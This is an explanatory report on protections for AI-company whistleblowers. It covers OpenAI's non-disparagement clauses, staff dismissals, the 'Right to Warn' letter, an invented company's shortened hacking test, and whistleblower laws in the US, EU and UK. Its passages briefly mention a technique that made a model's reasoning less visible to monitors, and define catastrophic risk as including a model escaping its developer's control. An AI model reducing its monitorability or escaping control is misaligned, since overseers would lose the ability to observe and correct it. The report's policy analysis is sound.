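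Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then reported on company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

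Altman may well have been right that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, but the company wouldn't have needed to if nearly everyone obeyed the threat.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, though in severance agreements rather than as a condition of keeping vested equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024. He said the company was removing the clauses and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

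### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Nobody outside the company knew what the alleged leak contained. The Decoder guessed in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* that it concerned Q*, a secret project on AI reasoning.

Aschenbrenner gave a more mundane explanation in a podcast interview that June. He said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing anything sensitive. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time, and that the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security. He said the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said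 the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

If his account of the document is right, he and OpenAI disagreed about whether a planning date was a secret. He could have settled that by getting written approval before he sent the document. Relying on what colleagues normally did gave him little protection once the company objected.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They argued that whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared didn't yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to make four commitments.

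| Request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism about risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic; less clear at other developers |
| An anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. Both companies have anonymous internal channels, but neither channel leads directly to an independent expert body |
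| A culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Partly met. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have signed a public petition, but the dismissals of October 2026 may have made staff more cautious |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Not met. No leading developer has publicly agreed to it |

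Companies were least likely to accept the request about confidential information, because it lets the employee judge when other routes have failed. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that staff shouldn't release more than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. But if an employee released information because they thought the process was inadequate, a company that disagreed would still have lost control of the information.

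### The dismissals of October 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was working much more closely with outside safety organisations, so more of its staff had reasons to talk to them. Three of those staff were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He was also METR's technical contact for the investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Balesni, who had helped found the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked on the same investigation and was trying to get companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. According to Korbak and colleagues, she coined the term "pacing" as used in "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

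On September 1, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak and tried to trace it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI may have been especially suspicious of its staff at the time, because one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

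The team reportedly found that disappearing messages were turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. With OpenAI's permission, Redwood had helped investigate the breach, so contact with its staff wasn't suspicious in itself.

OpenAI dismissed all three around October 1. Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

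A week later the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They asked for clear rules on outside contact and urged the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to back away from embedding outside auditors. They also asked it to avoid any development that would make its models harder to monitor.

OpenAI replied the next morning that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

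Nobody disputes the three researchers' roles or that OpenAI dismissed them. Much of the rest is disputed or unknown.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they share confidential information outside? | They mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" | They never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders | Disputed |
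| What did they write to Greenblatt? | It reportedly suspected that they had passed on details of model designs | They deny breaking any rules | Contents unknown |
| Did Korbak exceed his role as METR's contact? | Its public statements don't link the dismissals to METR | OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR | Disputed |
| Did Balesni have permission for his work with other companies? | It has given no specific public answer | Board members and executives knew about the work, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details | Unknown |
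| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | It has given no specific public answer | She opened one email by accident, through access that IT had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes | She agrees that she opened it; the rest is unconfirmed |
| Who was behind The Information's article? | It has not publicly named a source | They weren't, and the article undermined their own work | Unknown |
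| Were the rules clear? | Yes | For the breach investigation, policies "were being developed in real time" | Disputed |

On October 29 Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered. None of the three appears to have sued the company, and California's lawsuit is about the July breach and OpenAI's testing.

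### Retaliation or a breach of trust?

Some evidence supports the claim that OpenAI retaliated against the three, meaning that it punished them for raising concerns. Two had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. All three cared about keeping models monitorable, and OpenAI had just released one that was harder to monitor. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If he is quoting the company accurately, its complaint was about how much he talked and didn't identify a secret he gave away.

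Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, also note that OpenAI dismissed METR's contact two days after signing the White House Accord, and less than three weeks after Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. In their view, the company promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for doing so. But a company's promise to open its records doesn't let each employee choose which ones to hand over. Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job shows that he was supposed to talk to them, but not that he was authorized to share all of the information he gave them.

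Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI has not carried out a general purge of critics. The company let METR publish its findings on the breach and isn't known to have dismissed anyone for signing the petition, although it had helped shape the wording.

The evidence for a genuine breach is mostly OpenAI's own statement that it investigated thoroughly and found several violations. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect. The Journal's account refers to model designs instead. OpenAI may have been investigating both, or the reports may describe the same material differently.

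The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of a leak than they seem. Suppose 60% of safety researchers who never leak use them for privacy, and 90% of those who leak use them too. If you thought there was a 20% chance that someone had leaked, finding the setting turned on in their phone should raise your estimate only to about 27%. Deleted messages can't help an innocent person show that they didn't leak, which is a good reason not to use disappearing messages for work.

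OpenAI's silence about details is also hard to interpret. An employer may avoid discussing former staff in public for legal reasons, or because the details are secret. Neither reason would stop OpenAI from giving each of the three researchers a written explanation. One allegation now circulating is that they shared a board-level memo, but the researchers say the company never asked them about it.

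Both explanations could be true. An employee can break a real rule and still suffer retaliation, if the company would have forgiven a colleague who caused it less trouble. OpenAI's treatment of other staff is therefore important evidence. Suppose 20 people in other departments had discussed unpublished work with outsiders without permission. If OpenAI warned them but dismissed these three, that would point to retaliation, even if each of the three had broken a rule. If it dismissed most of the 20 as well, the three dismissals would look like strict enforcement.

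Other records could also help decide between the two readings:

- the written rules on outside contact when each conversation took place, and any approvals from managers or board members
- the material that Balesni edited and sent, and whatever METR and Greenblatt still have
- Wang's requests to IT, and the times at which she opened the email and reported it
- what the people who made the decision had written about the three before the leak inquiry began.

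Wang's account would be the easiest to check, since IT records could confirm or contradict most of it in an afternoon. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies that received the letter, could review all of this without publishing any secrets, though a reviewer from outside OpenAI would be more convincing.

The public evidence doesn't establish either reading. The researchers' complaint about unclear rules is more plausible than OpenAI suggested in its reply, because the breach investigation had no precedent and the company was inviting outsiders in faster than before. OpenAI could answer much of that complaint by publishing the rules that applied in September.

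### The January 2026 dismissal

OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised child-safety concerns. The company said its decision had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against anyone.

The two sides disagree about why she left. The public hasn't seen the evidence behind the discrimination complaint. The short interval gives some reason to suspect retaliation, but someone who objects to a launch can also mistreat a colleague, and an employer has to act on a serious complaint whenever it arrives.

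It would help to know when the colleague complained. If it was before she objected to the launch, retaliation is less likely, though the company could still have used an old complaint as a pretext. It would also help to know who investigated, whether that person had a stake in the launch, and what OpenAI did in similar cases where the accused hadn't opposed a product. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove that this dismissal was retaliation. The same lack of evidence makes it hard for OpenAI to convince outsiders that it wasn't retaliation.

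### Rules for talking to evaluators

Clear rules on outside contact would help OpenAI even if it was right to dismiss all three researchers. They would also help Anthropic, which said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. As a company lets in more outsiders, its staff will more often have to decide on the spot whether to answer a question.

Tern could give its evaluator written permission before an outside team arrives:

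> From March 1 to April 30 you may answer questions from the three people named below about the hacking test, including its schedule, its results and anything that went wrong. You may show them test records on our systems. Please don't discuss model designs, customers' data or how we store our models. If you aren't sure about a question, ask Ruth Adler in security, who will reply within one working day. Use the shared channel, which keeps all messages for two years. If you share too much by mistake, tell Ruth. We'll ask the team to delete it, and we won't discipline you for an honest mistake that you report.

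This protects Tern as well. Its secrets stay with three people who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and it hears about mistakes quickly because staff aren't afraid to report them. The saved messages also protect the evaluator if someone later alleges a leak, because they show what the evaluator said.

The phrase "anything that went wrong" matters because a company could otherwise write a list of permitted subjects that leaves out every embarrassing one. Ruth's deadline matters too, because if she could take a month to reply, she could block a question without refusing it.

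However, staff may be reluctant to criticise a manager in a permanent record that the manager can read. The outside team should therefore also be able to interview people privately, on the same permitted subjects, without telling Tern who said what. Managers of a small team may still guess, so the outside team should also interview people who have nothing alarming to report.

Tern's contract with the outside team should repeat these protections, because a manager can withdraw an internal memo at any time. It should bar Tern from punishing staff for honest answers within the agreed subjects. It should also let the outside team say publicly that Tern blocked a question or removed a contact, even if the details stay secret. Tern could still discipline someone who deliberately sent out a model design. But someone with no stake in the findings should check the evidence before Tern dismisses a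 contact during the review or soon after it.

The evaluator needs separate permission to contact a safety group or former colleague, because that contract doesn't cover them. Sometimes the evaluator can avoid needing permission by asking a general question, such as how many days a good hacking test usually takes. That works only if the question doesn't reveal Tern's new schedule, and a former colleague may well guess why the evaluator is asking.

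If Tern refuses permission and the evaluator still believes people outside the company need to know, a private safety group may be the wrong place to take the information. Such a group can offer advice but can't make Tern restore the seven missing days. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, said after the October dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. A government authority may have more power to act, and the law is more likely to protect an employee who goes to one.

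## Reporting to the authorities and the laws that protect it

The law can protect employees from retaliation when they report to a government authority, but only if the report meets the law's conditions, and those conditions exclude many of the dangers AI staff worry about. This section describes the law as of early December 2026. It is not legal advice, and anyone with a real case should see a lawyer before relying on it.

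### What decides whether the law protects a report

The evaluator at Tern learned that the launch manager had cut a hacking test from ten days to three. Whether the evaluator can safely report this to an authority depends on who the evaluator is, what the report is about, who receives it, how sure the evaluator needs to be, and what they can claim if Tern punishes them.

Whistleblower laws usually protect employees but often exclude contractors, although developers hire many contractors to test models. Protection also depends on who receives the report. An email that is protected when sent to an attorney general can be grounds for firing if it goes to a journalist. In most places, people who report a concern need only reasonable grounds for their belief and stay protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

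The legal protection is also limited, because Tern can still dismiss the evaluator the next morning. The law mostly gives the evaluator a claim against Tern afterwards, and the evaluator may have to live without a salary while the claim proceeds.

### Dangers that break no law

The biggest problem is that most whistleblower laws were written for fraud, pollution and similar offences, so they protect people who report a violation. Cutting a test to three days may be reckless without breaking any law, and an employee who reports it may not be protected.

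Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an OpenAI employee had warned a government body of the danger before the Hugging Face break-in, it's unclear whether any law would have protected that person. Their reason is that there is no single federal whistleblower law, and the private-sector ones mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress passed the main financial laws only after disasters, Sarbanes-Oxley after the collapse of Enron and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 crisis. Groups lobbying for a federal AI law made a similar point, that earlier whistleblowers often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

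One remedy is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" whether or not anyone has broken a law. Federal employees have had this protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The word "specific" still excludes many reports. An evaluator's warning that "advanced AI could kill everyone" probably wouldn't qualify, however sincere. A report that "this test found four of our last seven serious problems after day three, and we are now stopping on day three" has a much better chance.

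Lawmakers can also make more unsafe conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower laws cover it. California did some of both.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year. As of late January 2026, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use to train a model, so staff may know better than outsiders whether the law covers their company.

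California's SB 53 creates a new protection for reporting dangers and leaves in place an older one for reporting violations, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the bill.

| | Reporting a danger | Reporting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
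| **What** | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | A breach of any law, including SB 53's own rules |
| **To whom** | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or another employee who can investigate or fix it |
| **Belief** | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

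Contractors get neither protection, though LawAI thinks some who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

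Under these limits, LawAI points out, a risk of 49 deaths doesn't count as catastrophic, and a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may not either. An attack that a person directs is outside the definition, however large it is. For the Tern evaluator, the risk that the model will break into a power company by itself could count as catastrophic, but the risk that criminals will use it to do the same thing does not.

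The list of recipients has gaps too. Companies report safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the new protection doesn't extend to a covered employee who reports a danger there. LawAI doubts that "a federal authority" includes members of Congress. Journalists and outside safety groups aren't on the list, even in an emergency.

The protection for reporting violations covers some broken safety promises, because SB 53 turned several such promises into legal duties. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about it or about catastrophic risk. A breach carries a penalty of up to $1 million. So if Tern's framework promised ten days of hacking tests, any employee could report the cut to the state as a violation.

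Tern promised only "appropriate testing", which gives the evaluator little to report. A vague framework protects the company because it is hard to break and leaves staff with fewer violations they can safely disclose. If Tern published a system card claiming ten days of testing, the evaluator would be in a much stronger position.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers in California must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations of SB 53. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

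The quarterly duty is probably the most valuable part. It means executives can't keep a run of complaints from the board for long.

LawAI found that under SB 53 an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the new section if the company punished them. SB 53 does not expressly prohibit a company from trying to find out who wrote a report.

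An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees. While the case continues, a court can order the company to stop the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The order stays in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to issue it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other staff from speaking up.

The state's own penalty is a weak deterrent. According to LawAI, it is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A damages claim or a court order would deter such a company more.

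### The late amendments

In July 2025 the bill still covered "employees and contractors" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but by September the California Legislature's summary mentioned only employees. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late changes that limited coverage to certain safety staff and to cases of serious harm or extreme risk.

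It is hard to establish who asked for the changes. The San Francisco Public Press, Winshell's newspaper, obtained the legislative file, which showed that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, couldn't recall the details of the final negotiations, and a spokesperson declined to name the people involved. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cautioned in one analysis that some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments printed late the previous week.

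SB 53 partly addresses this criticism by expressly preserving every employee's right to report violations, so an engineer outside the safety team can still tell the state that the company broke its framework. Before SB 53, California's general whistleblower law didn't cover dangers that broke no law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credited SB 53 with requiring a secure channel and making companies tell staff about their rights.

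LawAI adds that safety staff are probably best placed to judge a catastrophic risk. That is a reason to take their reports more seriously, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to punish an engineer who notices the same danger. "Illusion" describes the position of contractors well but is too strong for the law as a whole.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Unlike California's law, the act has no whistleblower section, so staff have to rely on an older general law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law.

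The older law protects AI staff better than SB 53 in several ways. Since January 2022 it has covered current and former employees and many independent contractors. It protects someone who reasonably believes that an employer's practice breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. They can report to a range of public bodies, including Congress, but must first make a good-faith effort to tell the employer unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger.

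Illinois has joined New York, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as the exception among the states. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a government agency about a practice that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act generally doesn't cover independent contractors.

Illinois also has a new frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. SB 315 creates legal duties, and employees will be able to report breaches of them under the general act, whatever SB 315 itself adds for whistleblowers. The same will be true of the RAISE Act in New York.

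### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports in November 2025. People who used the tool before August 2026 could report confidentially but didn't yet have the protection of Article 87.

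The directive covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders, among others. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI considers important in places where both partners in a couple work in AI. It protects public disclosure in some circumstances. Each country applies the directive through its own laws, so procedures and penalties differ.

Reports under Article 87 must still concern a breach, which the directive defines broadly to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. An employee could argue that a three-day test fails that duty. The argument is weaker for a model that the company uses only internally, since the Act may not cover it. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but European employment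 law is unlikely to protect their job.

The UK's protection dates from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and it matters for frontier AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A worker can report that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" without having to identify an offence. The worker must reasonably believe that the danger exists and that the disclosure is in the public interest. A confidentiality clause can't override the protection.

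The word "likely" may cause difficulty for reports of catastrophic risks. In a case about legal obligations, a tribunal read the word to mean "more probable than not", and few AI safety staff think that any single launch is more likely than not to hurt someone. A worker could answer that exposing people to a 2% chance of disaster already endangers them, but tribunals would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

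The law sets stricter conditions for reporting outside the company. A worker who goes to an official body must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's remit. Each regulator covers its own area, such as data protection for the Information Commissioner, and the danger from a frontier model may not fall within any of these areas. Workers who win their case can receive unlimited compensation, and a dismissed worker has seven days to ask the tribunal to keep their pay going until the hearing.

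### Securities, trade secrets and federal contracts

American securities law covers a narrow class of reports, but its protections for them are often strong. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. The SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, the Dodd-Frank Act has protected employees from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC before it happened, so someone who complains only to a manager doesn't qualify. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal complaints about fraud, mainly at companies listed on a stock exchange.

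These securities laws don't cover danger alone. A short safety test falls under them only if the company misled investors, for instance by telling them that it tests every model for ten days. More AI staff will be able to use the laws as developers such as OpenAI sell shares to the public.

Employees may also worry that the company will sue them for revealing trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't forbid the company to dismiss the employee, and it doesn't cover a report about a danger that the employee knows is legal.

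The law also forbids federal contractors to punish employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain recipients, including members of Congress and an agency's inspector general. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so this law may protect their staff. It is unclear how far it reaches when the danger has little to do with the contract, which is a question for a lawyer. congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026) records a bill that would extend the protection to cases where a federal employee orders the reprisal. The bill was on the House calendar for November 30, according to Newsroom America.

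### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. It would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress and people inside the company who can act, among others.

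Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting people who disclose a danger, but the U.S. Senate text protects disclosures about the company's failure to deal with that danger. It would therefore help the Tern evaluator to have a dated message reporting the four late findings to the manager, and the reply, "We have to match Kestrel."

An employee who suffered retaliation would first have to complain to the Department of Labor within 90 days, under procedures taken from an aviation safety law. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, the employee could usually go to a federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration first.

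Like SB 53, the bill doesn't protect employees who report to journalists or private safety groups. It also protects only "lawful" acts, which could exclude an employee who broke into a colleague's account to get the evidence.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act isn't law. PolicySoup's page on the bill lists it as still in committee, where the Senate sent it on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried a faster route by filing nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote, and praised the amendment for covering contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate ordered dozens of other amendments filed that month "to lie on the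 table", meaning they were available for a vote but hadn't had one. It's unclear whether the whistleblower amendment ever got a vote. It will protect staff only if it's included in a defence act that the president signs.

Rival bills are no further along. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, has its own whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues supported only "to an extent". After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote on another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By December 4 that bill had two main competitors, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026),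 and none of the three was law.

### The shortened test under each law

The table assumes that the evaluator works in the place concerned, has told the manager, and has no evidence beyond the schedules, the launch manager's message and the record of late findings.

| Law | In force | Would it protect a report to an authority? | What would strengthen the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, danger (SB 53) | January 2026 | Doubtful. The evaluator is probably a covered employee, but a short test doesn't by itself show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | A result suggesting that the model can carry out major attacks on its own |
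| California, violation (section 1102.5) | Yes | Probably not, since Tern promised only "appropriate testing" | A system card that claims ten days |
| New York, section 740 | January 2022 in its present form | Quite possibly, because the late findings make the danger fairly specific | Details of the harm those four problems could have caused |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | January 2025 in its present form | Quite possibly, for the same reason | The same details |
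| EU AI Act, Article 87 | August 2026 | Possibly, as a breach of the duty to evaluate models | A written commitment to EU regulators about testing |
| UK, 1998 act | Yes | Uncertain, because no official body may have a matching remit; a report to Tern itself is safer | A link to an existing regulator's work, such as data protection |
| Federal securities law | Yes | No | A false statement to investors |
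| Defend Trade Secrets Act | May 2016 | It could prevent a trade-secret claim, but only if the evaluator suspects a violation; it gives no job protection | Grounds to suspect a violation |
| Federal contractor law | Yes | Possibly, if Tern has a federal contract | A government customer that will use the model |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not law | No. If Congress passed it, quite possibly | Proof that managers knew about the late findings and did nothing |

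The evaluator's records would be the same in every row. An evaluator in New York would have a reasonable claim, while a colleague who ran the same test in San Francisco might have none. Most of the leading American developers are based in California.

### After a report

A law that protects the reporter doesn't necessarily require anyone to act on the report. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and passes calls to the appropriate agency. But LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course. No federal authority has established that it is responsible for catastrophic AI risks either. EU countries must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

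Even an authority that acts quickly would struggle to read the evaluator's report, understand the test and contact Tern before next Tuesday's launch. Reporting to an authority is better suited to a practice that will continue, such as cutting the test for every model.

California can pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. SB 53 doesn't guarantee that the authorities will keep an employee's name confidential, so employees should ask about confidentiality before giving their names.

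Suppose Tern dismisses the evaluator three weeks after a protected report, citing poor performance. Under SB 53 the evaluator must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it needn't have been the main reason. Tern then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway. Bad performance reviews from before the report would help Tern. If all the reviews were good until the report, or colleagues with worse ones kept their jobs, Tern would probably lose. In the EU the burden moves to the employer sooner, once the employee shows that they made a report and suffered harm.

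Anonymity complicates this. An anonymous reporter who later needs protection may have to prove that the company had worked out who they were.

Few people are known to have used these laws at an AI company. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements that year. He has also said that AI whistleblowers came forward to say "that things aren't right", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Senator*. No public court decision has settled who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. A lawsuit by the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October could test some of these questions, but SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

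From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that covered employees have made. This may provide the first official figures on such reports.

Besides AIWI, several organisations help employees who need independent advice. In the United States, the Government Accountability Project represents whistleblowers, and The Signals Network and Psst.org support people in the technology industry. Senator Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that all three back his bill. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free advice line.

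An evaluator can first consult a lawyer without revealing any secrets, by describing the job, the state they work in and the general kind of problem. They can then ask which authority could receive a report and what evidence they may lawfully keep. The lawyer should also check the filing deadlines, because some expire within months of a dismissal.

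## Joint letters, resignations and public warnings

An employee whose report has little legal protection can still join colleagues in an open letter, or resign and publicly explain why. Neither requires them to reveal a secret. Whether either works depends on how much the company needs its staff and who else takes notice.

### Where employees' power comes from

Frontier developers depend on a fairly small number of people who know how to train their models, which gives those people leverage. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, almost all of the company's staff threatened to leave. Fortune (2025) recounts that pressure from employees and investors got him reinstated five days later. Fortune linked his removal to internal disagreements over safety, so pressure from staff doesn't always make a developer more cautious.

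A company also has to keep hiring, and recruits notice when its staff complain in public. In 2018, Google staff complained publicly about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Hundreds signed a letter and several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, according to Fortune (2026).

Insiders are more credible than most outside critics because they have seen the work and often lose money by criticising it. They can also sign a joint letter with people at rival companies, whereas executives who agreed to slow down together might break competition law.

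### What limits it

Unvested shares make leaving expensive. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, according to a former researcher quoted in Axios' *Scoop*.

Some staff are also much easier to replace than others. Tern, the invented company, could probably replace three of its twenty record reviewers within two months, but its next model would be late if the only three people who can run its largest training job quit. The staff who build models may therefore have more power to delay a launch than those who find the dangers.

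Managers also control what staff know, which limits what staff can object to. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. According to Quartz (2026), they worried in part that they would never learn how the military used their technology.

A resignation does less harm to a company if its models can do most of the departing person's work, and AI is doing more of the research. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. Alex Cloud, who works there, said in July that he had written his own code a year earlier, but that he now gives Claude instructions and it runs the experiments. For now, though, losing someone who directs a dozen AI agents could still set a company back, because that person may be the only one who understands all twelve jobs.

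### Two letters compared

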